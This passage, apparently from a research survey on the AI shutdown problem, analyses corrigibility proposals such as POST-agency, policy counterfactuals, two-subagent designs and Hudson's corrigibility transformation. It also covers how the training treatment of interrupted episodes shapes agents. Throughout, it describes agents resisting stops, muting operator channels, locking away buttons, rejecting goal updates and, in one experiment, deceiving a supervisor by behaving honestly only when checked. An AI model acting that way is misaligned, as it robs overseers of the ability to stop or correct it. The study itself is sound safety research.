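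Suppose Commit needs a helper program that has a 2% chance of ignoring a stop order, while Checkpoint always stops. With equal weights, Commit scores 100 − 0.02k and Checkpoint scores 80, so any k above 1,000 rules out Commit. Because the model has finitely many policies, some k is large enough to rule out every disobedient one. But k may have to be enormous if a policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of staying on after a stop order.

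**Vigilance** is the hardest part to justify. In the earlier example of a system that gains from manipulating its operator, Carey and Everitt give the pressed term an arbitrary weight β, which corresponds to a stop probability q with odds q/(1 − q) = β. The agent manipulates the operator for every positive β, so no q between 0 and 1 would prevent the manipulation.

**Caution** fails in the database example. If all three plans stop reliably, this shutdown utility gives each of them 0 in the pressed case, so the agent ranks them by U_N alone and chooses Commit at any q below 1. The agent obeys a stop, but the company is then left with −60. A shutdown utility that counted the broken database would restore the thresholds at 0.2 and 0.5.

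**The existence of an obedient policy** is an easy condition to satisfy if the off switch works, because always shutting down is obedient. The problem arises when no other kind of policy is obedient. Suppose the channel loses one order in a thousand and the agent can't improve it. Any policy that waits for an order might then miss it. With equal weights, Commit scores 100 − 0.001k, so if k is above 100,000, the agent prefers to shut down without starting, which makes it useless even though the proposition still holds.

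Carey and Everitt explain that weaker requirements would not guarantee control. An agent that obeyed only the orders it expected might ignore a person who unexpectedly changed their mind. They also acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on what the human really values. A designer who could write those values down exactly would need a stop button much less.

### Many possible stop times

A real operator can usually stop an agent at many different moments, and a single probability q doesn't describe when the stop comes. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, handles this by starting from the agent's preferences. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is a complete course of events and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent can prefer one ten-step run to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step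 run and an eleven-step one. Cullen and colleagues' agents, which Thorstad criticised, learned roughly this pattern in simple grid worlds.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between run lengths has no reason to resist being stopped, so it wouldn't choose at random between resisting a stop and allowing it. A competent agent never gives any possible length a probability of exactly zero, so its options are all gambles over the same set of lengths, and resisting only changes how likely each length is. Thornley compares the agent to a customer whose ice cream flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer who doesn't prefer any flavour has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

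In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a stop or resist it. The table shows how many paperclips it makes before an early stop and before a late one.

| Action | Chance of an early stop | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A factual planner resists because 1.8 is more than 1.2. The POST agent compares the actions separately for each run length. Allowing the stop gives one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it.

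This comparison doesn't settle cases in which one action is better in short runs and the other in long runs. With further conditions that competent agents could be expected to meet, Thornley proves that the agent chooses the action with the highest total

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + …

where X₁ is what the action leads to if the run has length 1, u₁ is the agent's utility for runs of that length, and so on for the other lengths. The real probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the total. The agent may know them perfectly well, but they don't affect its choice.

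The scales of the different utilities replace q. If an extra dollar in runs of one length adds as much to the total as 50 cents in runs of another, the agent acts as if the first length were half as likely. A designer can therefore make the agent act on any fixed set of probabilities. Thornley proposes setting the scales by training the agent to be indifferent between chosen pairs of gambles. With only two run lengths, the scheme reduces to a fixed q.

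### Investment and recklessness

A POST agent can still invest. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can either take $1 now or forgo it to earn $3 if it reaches a further step. If the short and long runs have equal weight, the immediate dollar counts once in each, for a total of 2. The investment totals 3, so the agent invests. It would take the dollar only if the short run had more than twice the weight of the long run, equivalent to a probability of an early stop above 2/3.

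Thornley presents this as an advantage over the designs of Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents invest even when they are almost certain to be stopped before the investment pays off. But a POST agent's scales can become outdated, as q can. If the probability of an early stop rose to 0.99, the investment would be worth 3 cents, but an agent with equal scales would still choose it over the dollar.

An agent that plans with a fixed q also ignores the risk that its own behaviour will get it stopped. Thornley describes an agent that can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and another $100 later if it isn't stopped early. Stealing raises the chance of an early stop from 1% to 99%, which cuts its expected earnings from $100 to $3. Thornley's agent steals anyway, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is stopped early. An agent with a fixed q would make the same mistake for the same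 reason.

Thornley replies that because the agent doesn't resist being stopped, people can stop it and retrain it to dislike stealing, and could do the same for each reckless habit they discovered. That works for a theft that someone can repay, but it is less reassuring if the reckless action does lasting harm before anyone can intervene. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) acknowledges this limit for agents that accept correction in general.

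An agent that takes no care to avoid shutdown can still take care to avoid accidents. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car hasn't been shut down and its run is no shorter. In the example, a robot that crosses a busy road has an even chance of earning 4 or 0 before its scheduled shutdown, while one that waits for a gap is sure of 3. Both runs have the same length, so the robot compares an expected 2 from crossing with 3 from waiting, and it waits.

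### Run length as evidence

POST-agency resembles conditioning on the signal more than intervening on it. The agent evaluates an action's outcomes given that the run lasted a certain time, which can be evidence about other things. This helps with the bet on people's intentions. Reaching and pressing match at every run length, so the agent values the bet at −1 and refuses it.

The disadvantage is that the agent can manage the news. In Thornley's version, the agent has earned $2 and a coin toss determines what happens next. In one case, it runs for a long time but earns nothing more. In the other, it will probably be stopped early, but it earns another $3 if it isn't. The agent can prepare by building a robot that resists the stop only in the second case. The robot raises the chance of earning the $3 from 0.1 to 0.4.

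Without the robot, a long run earns an average of $2.50. With the robot, the coin has landed well in a larger share of long runs, so the average rises to about $3.33. A short run earns $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot if it is free. If the agent instead intervened on the run length, the coin would remain fair and a long run would be worth $3.50 with or without the robot.

Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice, mainly because the robot would cost something. The agent pays for it at both run lengths, so with equal scales it builds the robot only if the cost is below about 42 cents. The agent must also commit itself before the toss, because once the coin has landed it gains nothing by resisting, as in the paperclip example. Thornley adds that the cheapest way to commit would probably be out in the open, where people could notice it and shut the agent down.

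Conditioning can also make resistance attractive without any coin. Suppose an agent that resisted and survived would see this as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make 10 paperclips in a long run instead of 2. Resisting would then total 10, compared with 4 for allowing the stop. Thornley argues that surviving after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting. In the example, that effort raises its chance of avoiding an early stop only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

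### Tiny chances of surviving a stop order

Criticizing Thornley's 2025 paper on POST-agency, Hudson objects that an agent of this kind treats a very small chance of continuing through a shutdown command as a certainty. Hudson also says the approach can reduce performance, as it does in the theft example.

Hudson doesn't work through a case, but the total above shows how one could arise. Suppose an order to stop has arrived and the agent has one chance in a million of running for another step. It can write handover notes, worth 1 if it stops now, or prepare its next batch of records, worth 3 if it continues. If the scales are equal, it prepares the batch, even though the batch's expected value is only 0.000003. The agent uses its last moments badly, though it isn't sacrificing anything to resist being stopped. The word "guaranteed" slightly overstates the problem, because the short run still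 has its own weight alongside the fixed weight on the long run.

Making the weight of the longer run a million times smaller would correct the agent's behaviour after the order. But the agent would then have almost no reason to invest beforehand, when it was likely to keep running. The same weights apply in both situations because they depend only on the length of the run.

The strength of Hudson's objection depends on what counts as the end of a run. If a run ends when the agent actually halts, even a tiny chance of continuing after the signal creates a longer run with its own full weight. If it ends when the signal arrives, as Thornley suggests for the robot, continuing afterwards doesn't make the run longer, and the objection is much weaker. The designer must then make the agent prefer to halt properly among runs in which the signal arrives at the same time.

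## Replacing the fixed number: default policies, corrected weights and two-part agents

A fixed q does not reflect what the agent learns. If the agent discovers that the new disk is faulty, the real probability of a stop rises from 0.3 to 0.9, but q stays where the designer set it. Letting q follow the agent's forecast would turn the agent back into a factual planner. The designer needs a weight that changes with facts about the job but not with the agent's interference.

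### What a default policy would have led to

Armstrong and O'Rourke get such a weight from a method they call the policy counterfactual. The designer chooses a default policy, and the weight on the shutdown utility is the probability that someone would have pressed the signal if the agent had followed that policy from the start. For an agent that has observed a history h, the weight is

w(h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(press | s, default policy)

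where the sum runs over the possible starting states s of the world. The agent then maximises (1 − w) U_N + w U_S. Observations can change the first factor, because they tell the agent which starting state it is probably in. The agent's plans change neither factor, so they can't shift the average value of w.

In the database example, the default policy could be to follow Checkpoint and leave the operator's channel alone. The weight starts at 0.3, rises to 0.9 if the agent finds a fault in the disk, and falls to 0.1 if it finds the disk is sound. Muting the channel doesn't change the weight, since the default policy never mutes anything. The agent would lose 5 units by muting and gain nothing.

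The default policy doesn't have to be a good way to act. Armstrong and O'Rourke return to their concert robot, which gave everyone a wristband so that it could sell more drinks. The robot loses a point whenever it asks a customer for ID, and another whenever it serves someone without a wristband. They take "always ask for ID" as the default. Following this policy would earn the robot an average of −1 per customer. But under the policy, a customer would have a wristband exactly when they were an adult, so the new reward depends on age. The robot gains a point for serving an adult and loses one for serving a teenager, whether or not the customer has a wristband.

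When a customer looks adult, there is a 2/3 chance that they are. Giving that customer a wristband and then a drink is worth

2/3 − 99/300 − 1/300 = 1/3

where the second term covers teenagers who get a drink and the third covers those whom a human check catches first. Asking for ID would be worth −1 + 2/3 = −1/3. For a customer who looks too young, refusing the wristband is worth 0. Giving one is worth −2/300, because a wristband can't make the customer any older and a human check may find the mistake. The robot therefore gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults.

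This kind of agent values side bets correctly. The default policy sets the weight on each utility, and the agent uses its real forecast of the signal for everything else. At p = 0.3, it refuses the losing bet that the never-pressed agent accepts, provided winnings count equally under U_N and U_S.

But an agent that values bets on the signal correctly can also have a reason to influence the signal. If it held a ticket that paid 100 when no stop came, cutting the probability of a stop from 0.3 to 0.01 would add 29 to the ticket's value. The agent would therefore give up 5 to mute the channel, while an agent that intervenes with a fixed q would not.

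Fallenstein's lottery device gains the agent nothing, because an agent following the default policy never builds it. The device's presses therefore don't affect w, and the ticket keeps its real odds of one in a million.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that people can no longer control the agent through the real signal. If a manager took away a drunk adult's wristband, the robot would keep serving that customer. In the database example, suppose the starting state determines only whether the disk is faulty, and the operator's oversights and false alarms are random. A real press makes a fault 75% likely, so w rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. After a direct order to stop, the agent would still give U_N a weight of 0.3. If finishing the job added 100 to U_N, the agent would ignore the order unless doing so reduced U_S by more than about 43. The designer would need a separate mechanism,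 such as Holtman's switch, to make the agent obey.

### Cancelling the agent's own influence

With Armstrong's weight translation, the agent's goal still depends on whether someone actually presses the button, but a correction removes the average change that the agent's own action causes. He developed it for agents that learn their goal while acting on it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later studied the problems with this kind of learning in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

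In *The best value indifference method so far*, Armstrong defines the correction one step at a time. In the notation used here, let w now be the agent's real estimate of the probability that it should follow U_S, and let w′ be the corrected weight that it plans with. The two start out equal. Before taking an action a, the agent calculates

bias(a) = w′(now) − E[w(next); a]

and after seeing what happens, it sets

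w′(next) = w(next) + bias(a)

The average of w′(next) then equals w′(now) for every action, although a particular observation can still move the weight a long way.

Suppose the agent inspects the disk. Its estimate will move from 0.3 to 0.9 with probability 0.25, or to 0.1 with probability 0.75. Weighted by probability, these average 0.3, so no correction is needed. If the agent also hid some error reports from the operator, the two estimates might fall to 0.84 and 0.04, which average 0.24. The correction adds 0.06 to each and brings them back to 0.9 and 0.1. The agent gains nothing by hiding the reports but still learns from the inspection.

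Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't work when the agent's influence is large. In Armstrong's example, the probability of a press is 1/2 until the agent takes an action that raises it to 3/4. Once the agent sees whether the button was pressed, its estimate becomes 1 or 0. The bias is 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, so the corrected weights would be 3/4 after a press and −1/4 after no press, but a probability can't be negative. Armstrong instead chooses the weights closest to these that lie between 0 and 1 and still average 1/2, using squared distance weighted by how likely each outcome is. The weight on U_S becomes 0 after no press, so it has to be 2/3 after a press to keep the average at 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

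| Outcome after the action | Probability | Goal without the correction | Goal with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 3/4 | U_S | U_S with probability 2/3, U_N with probability 1/3 |
| No press | 1/4 | U_N | U_N |

Armstrong also considers weights outside the usual range. After a press, the agent would maximise 3/4 U_S + 1/4 U_N, and after no press it would maximise 5/4 U_N − 1/4 U_S. This gives the agent a consistent goal in both cases, but the minus sign means that an agent nobody had stopped would gain by making an orderly halt harder. He notes that this version also loses a guarantee, because an agent that expected to learn its correct goal immediately might benefit from influencing what that goal would be.

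### Accurate bets and ignored orders

Armstrong claims that an agent with corrected weights never acts as if it believed something unlikely, so "its bets will be accurate." In his example, a ticket that pays 1 after a press is worth 0.75 to the agent once it has taken the action. An agent with a fixed q of 1/2 would still value the ticket at 0.5. As before, the claim holds only if winnings count equally under both utilities. A large enough bet would again give the agent a reason to interfere with the signal.

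The correction removes nearly all of the gain from the lottery device. Suppose U_N and U_S start with equal weight, and the agent arranges for the button to stay up only if its ticket wins. When the ticket loses, the correction gives U_N a weight of just under 1/2. Most of U_N's weight falls on cases in which the ticket has lost, so the agent can't plan as if it will win. With Fallenstein's payoffs of 100 and 10,000, U_N contributes 50.010 to the score with the device and 50.005 without it. The device therefore adds about 0.005 to this agent's score, compared with about 4,950 for an agent that conditions on the signal with q = 1/2.

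The agent can still make a larger gain by influencing the button without biasing it. Suppose the earlier coin is worth 10 under U_N on heads and nothing on tails, and the operator is equally likely to press or not. The agent builds a device that takes over the button and presses it only on tails. The probability of a press is still 1/2, so there is no bias to correct. But the agent now pursues U_N only when the coin has landed heads, which raises U_N's contribution to the score from 2.5 to 5. Armstrong says he dealt with bias first, and that extending the method to other kinds of influence turns it into the counterfactual approach. That approach brings back the default policy and its loss of real control.

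People lose some control under the corrected weights too. In the example above, the agent keeps pursuing U_N after one in three real orders to stop. If it mutes the operator's channel, it might instead halt when nobody has asked it to. If the agent cut the probability of a stop from 0.3 to 0.01 and no order came, it would have to give U_S a weight of 0.29/0.99, or about 0.29.

Armstrong accepts that accumulated bias can leave the agent with a reward that humans didn't choose. He replies that the agent will usually earn more when people agree with its goal, which discourages it from creating a mismatch, and that if it later manipulates people into agreeing, on average this only undoes its earlier manipulation. That is little help to an operator whose order the agent has just ignored, and an agent still pursuing U_N may have good reason to resist a second attempt. Armstrong next penalised the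 agent for biasing actions instead of only making it indifferent to them.

### Two subagents that must agree

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, build the agent from two subagents. One maximises U_N and plans as if an intervention had set the button to "not pressed". The other maximises U_S and plans as if an intervention had set it to "pressed". The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action. In the simplest version, the agent acts twice, and someone has one chance to press the button between the two actions.

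Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents can negotiate and make binding contracts. Each subagent plans as if the button were certain to end up in its favour, so each will agree to give the other full control if it doesn't. Once the state of the button is known, the agent therefore acts entirely on U_N or entirely on U_S. Before then, neither subagent has a reason to manipulate the button, since each plans as if nothing can affect it. Wentworth and Lorell are least sure of this last claim, because bets with outside agents might create such a reason.

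Requiring both subagents to agree can lead to a different choice than adding their weighted scores. Suppose the default action is to leave both databases alone, which is worth 0 under either utility. The subagent that expects a stop would veto Commit because −60 is worse than 0, even if an uninterrupted Commit were worth a million. An agent that uses a weighted sum with q = 0.1 would pick Commit, which scores 84 to Checkpoint's 74. Multiplying U_S by ten would change the weighted-sum agent's choice but not what the subagent vetoes.

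The same rule limits which helper programs the agent can build. A helper that maximised U_N and resisted shutdown would probably do worse than the default under U_S, so the second subagent would veto it.

Requiring the subagents to agree can leave the agent with more than one plan to choose from. Checkpoint and Quick both beat the default under both utilities, but Checkpoint scores higher under U_N and Quick under U_S. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the subagent that maximises U_N, which favours Checkpoint. In the comments on the proposal, they add that the two subagents should together behave like some kind of expected utility maximiser, whose probability for the button mostly reflects bargaining power. Maximising a weighted sum also selects Checkpoint for any q between 0.2 and 0.5. The designer may therefore still end up choosing something like q by setting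 the bargaining power.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises a related difficulty. A designer wants an agent with no preference between pressed and unpressed outcomes, but incomplete preferences of this kind tend to become complete. Here, negotiation could turn the two subagents back into an agent with a single ranking of outcomes.

### The default action and the power to refuse

The choice of default action matters because the shutdown subagent may prefer the default to every plan, even if the default is to do nothing, which seems the safest choice. If leaving the databases alone were worth 60 under U_S, that subagent would veto all three plans and the agent would do no work. Wentworth and Lorell list this first among the new problems their proposal creates. One reader suggested adding an action that does nothing and gives the shutdown subagent an extra point of reward. Another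 thought that finding a good default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

A veto can also block investment. A reader gave an example in which the default yields 0 at every step, while investing loses 1 in the first step and gains 10 in each later one. The subagent that is certain of a stop expects the loss and none of the gains, so it should veto the investment. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this depends on the shutdown utility, U_S, which needn't count the initial loss. The difficulty is then to choose a U_S that allows useful preparation but not plans like Commit.

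Another reader questioned whether bargaining power means anything when both sides have a veto, since either subagent could demand an equal share of the benefits and threaten to block everything otherwise. The reader considered vetoes that work only sometimes, but thought they would probably break the design. For example, if the veto on Commit failed one time in ten, the agent would sometimes take the old database apart.

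A longer job needs more subagents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest one for each time someone might first press the button, plus one for the case where nobody does. A reader objected that extending the method beyond shutdown, to every instruction people might give, would require exponentially many subagents with vetoes, and that at least one would almost certainly refuse, even if each rarely did. The reader thought the method might still work for shutdown alone.

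### Bets, the lottery and access to the button

Taylor pointed out in a comment that the subagents make the same losing bets about the people at the button as her own causal design does. Wentworth and Lorell suggested adding a third subagent that uses the real forecast and whose only goal is to win bets against the other two. This should correct the agent's probabilities, but they had no good argument about whether it would also make the agent try to influence the button. That seems a real risk, because the third subagent could profit by betting on a stop and then causing one.

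The lottery argument fails against the proposal because of the interventions, whether or not there are two subagents. One reader tried to revive the argument with three equally likely cases. Someone presses the button in the first case and nobody does in the second, and both utilities are 0 in each. In the third, the agent wins a lottery and gains control of the button, with U_N at 6 and U_S at −6. The subagents must decide what the agent should do with the button if it wins.

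| Decision if the agent wins | U_N, conditioning on no press | U_S, conditioning on a press | U_N, intervening | U_S, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the subagents conditioned on the button, both would gain 3 by agreeing to leave it unpressed, so agreement would offer no protection. If they use interventions, each assigns the lottery win its real probability of 1/3 whatever they decide, so neither gains anything. The reader accepted this answer. A later commenter on the proposal noted that Soares and his colleagues had also considered designs with the do-operator, though without subagents.

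The reader also objected that both subagents have a reason to keep the button's reading accurate but no reason to let people reach the button, so they might lock it in a vault surrounded by sensors. That objection went unanswered. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the agent will maintain the link that carries the reading, since an error could only hurt a subagent that is certain of a favourable result. But they concede that the proposal doesn't make the agent maintain the button or protect its operators. They also agreed with another reader that the second subagent wouldn't veto removing the button. The database agent would therefore keep its receiver working but could still lock the operator out of the control room.

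The online author tailcalled proposed a variant that would give the agent a reason to keep the button within reach. It intervenes on whether people want to press the button instead of on the button itself. The agent's utility is the sum of two terms. The first is whether a press shuts the agent down when someone wants to stop it, and the second is U_N when nobody does. A wish to stop the agent leads to a shutdown only if people can reach a working button, so locking the button away lowers the first term. Soares objected that real wishes have causes, and that an operator wants to stop the agent because of something it has done. A capable agent would notice this, and because its utility covers only cases in which its behaviour has no effect on what people want, it might defend itself until it saw signs of an intervention. Tailcalled replied that the agent could learn to treat wishes to stop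 it as an exception to ordinary cause and effect. Soares came to agree that an agent which assumed it couldn't affect these wishes would have no reason to deceive people about its aims. But he pointed out that anyone could win money from it by betting that people would want to stop it as soon as it did something frightening.

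## Setting the value through training data, and testing which value an agent uses

The designs so far need someone to write the agent's planning model or utility function by hand. Many agents get their behaviour from reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times and shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward. If an operator stops some of these attempts, called episodes, the trainer has to decide how to score them. This decision gives the trained agent a value for its stop signal, even if the trainer didn't have one in mind.

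Suppose a trainer has 1,000 episodes of the database job, and the agent erases the early backup in each one. Erasing it gains 20 if the disk is sound and loses 100 if the disk is faulty. The gain or loss appears only at the job's scheduled end, even if the operator stops the job early. The disk is faulty in 250 episodes. The operator stops 225 of those and 75 of the other 750, or 300 in total.

### Four ways to score a stopped episode

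The simplest choice is to end the episode at a stop, with no further reward. The learned value of a plan is then its average reward over stopped and unstopped episodes in their real proportions, so training produces a factual planner. If a stopped Commit counts as 0, as under effective disbelief with c = 0, muting the operator's channel raises Commit's average from 70 to about 94. An agent that happens to mute the channel in a few episodes will get more reward in them, and training will make muting more common.

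Ending the record at the stop also leaves out any harm that comes later. The stopped episodes contribute nothing to the score for erasing the backup, so that score averages 11, as if a stop had prevented the erasure. To get the real value of −10, the trainer must keep recording after the stop.

A trainer can instead fill in the rest of a stopped episode with an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. A stop then makes no difference to the score, so the agent learns to plan as if the stop will never come. Commit scores 100, and muting the channel does nothing except subtract 5.

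Filling in outcomes for stopped episodes can amount to either conditioning or intervening, depending on what the record contains, because the estimates have to come from episodes that continued. If the record includes the disk's error log, the trainer can match each stopped episode that had a faulty disk with the 25 faulty-disk episodes that continued, and fill in −100. Erasing the backup then averages −10, as it does under an intervention. Without the log, the trainer gives every stopped episode the average of the unstopped ones, 15.7, and the agent learns to erase the backup. The trainer therefore needs a record of whatever the operator reacted to, and some episodes that continued in each situation where operators usually press the button.

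Discarding the stopped episodes conditions the training data on the button not being pressed. Only 25 of the remaining 700 episodes had a faulty disk, so erasing the backup averages 15.7 instead of −10. Operators tend to stop jobs that are going badly, so discarding makes any action that provokes stops look better than it is. If the agent builds the arm that presses its button when a coin lands tails, the trainer discards all the tails episodes. The remaining episodes average 10, while watching the toss averages 5. Training can therefore teach an agent to manage the news even if the agent has no model of its stop button.

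Discarding requires only a label on each stopped episode, so a trainer might do it as routine cleaning. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that removing interrupted episodes is likely to introduce a bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which action b is worth γ/2 and action a is worth γ/3, where γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The agent is interrupted whenever it enters a certain state, and the trainer deletes the whole episode. Deletion can reverse a ranking like this. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 in a third of its episodes and 0 in the others. If the trainer deletes half of action a's episodes, all with reward 0, the remaining episodes average 2/3, so a appears better than b.

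The last option is to let a random draw, like Taylor's die, decide which episodes to stop, whatever the agent does. If the draw stops 300 of the 1,000 episodes, about 25% of each group will have a faulty disk (75 of the 300 stopped and 175 of the other 700), so erasing the backup averages −10 in both. The agent's learned score approximates J_q, where q is the share of episodes that the draw stops.

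Random stopping places the strictest requirements on the training data. The operator must not stop any episode that the random draw leaves running, because that would again leave too few faulty disks among the unstopped episodes. Some jobs must therefore continue when a sensible operator would have stopped them, and a trainer may be willing to allow that only in a simulation. The trainer must also score each episode by whether the draw triggered a stop order, not by whether the agent halted. Otherwise, an agent that muted its channel would turn stopped episodes into unstopped ones and learn that muting raises its score.

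| Treatment of stopped episodes | Value the agent learns to plan with | Score for erasing the backup | What the data must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with no further reward | The real p, including the agent's influence on it | 11, or −10 with later losses recorded | Ordinary episodes, with payoffs after the stop |
| Fill in the value of continuing | Never pressed | −10, or 15.7 if the record omits the fault | Whatever the operator reacted to, and some similar episodes that continued |
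| Discard | Never pressed, by conditioning | 15.7 | A label on each stopped episode |
| Stop at random | A fixed q, by intervening | −10 | Stops independent of everything else, and no other stops |

### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

The learning algorithm can also set the value. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half of the time, and whenever the robot is outside in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside yields about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important. They want the robot to learn as if nobody would interrupt it again.

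Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. The learning algorithm processes the result as if the agent had chosen to go inside. Whether the interruption affects what the agent learns depends on how the algorithm estimates an action's value.

The algorithm called Q-learning keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), for taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

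r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. If a human then forces the agent to do something else in s′, the maximum doesn't change. Q-learning therefore fills in the value of continuing without anyone telling it to. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. A forced action enters that estimate, so Sarsa learns the value of being interrupted.

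They prove that the difference can persist however long training lasts. In their example, an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying in one state, or 1 at every step by moving to another, where an operator sometimes forces it to take an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if the operator interrupts at least half of the time. Sarsa learns to stay where nobody will interrupt it, while Q-learning learns to move. A small change fixes Sarsa. Whenever an interruption occurs, the algorithm uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

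The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if stops always succeed. The agent must therefore ignore some stop orders during training. Orseau and Armstrong prove that ignoring a share c/log t of orders after t steps is enough, with c no larger than 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of orders after a million steps. They leave open whether the share can fall faster.

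The proofs also assume that the agent observes everything that matters about its current state. If the operator can see a faulty disk and the agent can't, Q-learning has the same problem as a trainer without the error log. The agent experiences the results of continuing mainly when the disk is sound, so it overestimates how good they are.

Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but they don't know whether every practical algorithm can have the property. They also set aside scheduled stops, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. An agent should prepare for those, which they suggest may need a completely different solution.

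### Off switches, whisky and oversight

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised this work to any case where the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. They compared four algorithms. Q-learning works as described above. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually carried out. An evolution strategy tries many policies and favours those with the highest total reward.

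In one test, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and a supervisor may halt it on the way unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent passes a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random.

A third test simulates oversight. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and can complete either honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real task, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. Before the real task, a supervisor checks what the agent would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

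| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Behaviour under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, would exploit the flaw in both, and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality |

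The oversight results were the same in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four algorithms here, even though they earn less reward, because they reveal the flaw to the supervisor. The evolution strategy learns to deceive the supervisor because it maximises the reward that its policies earn in practice. It produces a factual planner, as does a trainer who scores a stop as the end of an episode.

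The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore anything that changes their actions. The trainer can avoid this by recording the two kinds of change differently. If the record shows the move the drunk agent chose and treats the stumble as an event in the environment, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. Recording a human's stop order the same way would make Q-learning avoid the human. Someone therefore has to decide which events count as the stop signal, and a misclassified event gets the wrong value.

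### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson changes the reward instead of the algorithm. The agent gets an extra choice with every action: to accept or refuse any stop or change of goal that people request through a designated channel. Refusing costs nothing. The trainer then gives the agent the reward

Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses

where Q is the total future reward that the agent predicts under its original goal, and δ is a small bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward, because the prediction already includes the future.

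The next table applies the method to Commit, with δ = 1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Commit and refuse stops | 100 | 100 |
| Mute the channel, commit and refuse stops | 95 | 95 |
| Mute the channel, commit and accept stops | 93.4 | 96 |
| Commit and accept stops | 52 | 101 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by refusing, and if it couldn't refuse, it would mute the channel. After the transformation, it leaves the channel alone and accepts stops. It still chooses Commit over Checkpoint, because the prediction is made as if no stop will take effect. Hudson has therefore built a never-pressed agent. As in Holtman's models, people can still send an order in the imagined future, so the absence of an order doesn't make the disk look sound. Erasing the backup therefore scores −10.

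A designer can lose that advantage in training. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing have the same consequences, so Hudson lets the agent learn the value of both choices by making either one. But if the agent learned the value of refusing only from episodes without a request, it would see too few faulty disks, and erasing the backup would score 15.7 again. The training data must therefore include requests that the agent refused. Hudson suggests making the "accept" choice fail with some probability, which the trainer lowers during training.

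The protection also covers only designated channels. A power switch that nobody designated remains an obstacle to the original goal, so the agent has a reason to disable it. Hudson intends this, since an agent should resist strangers, but it makes an incomplete list of channels dangerous. Hudson adds that the reward discourages disabling a designated channel only if doing so leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

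### Hudson's experiments

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal. Each tile shut it down 90% of the time, unless the agent had pressed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was a designated channel, so the agent was supposed to accept a shutdown from that tile and disable the other. Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods.

With both tiles active, 89% of the transformed agents accepted shutdown, close to the 90% that the tile's odds allow. Only 6% of agents with ordinary training did. Adding a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for the goal, raised this only to 9%. Of the agents that had no option to refuse, 62.5% disabled the designated channel and none accepted a shutdown. When the undesignated tile was already off, 80% of them disabled the designated one. They had learned to interfere earlier because they couldn't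 refuse. All the transformed agents reached the goal when the designated channel was off, so the method didn't make them less capable in that case.

The second experiment tested a change of goal. An agent earned a reward of 1 for picking any fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received a signal to replace its policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents rejected about 95% of these updates, while transformed agents accepted about 98%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervision, so they gathered fewer ripe fruits. They picked an average of 0.33 fruits under supervision, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents.

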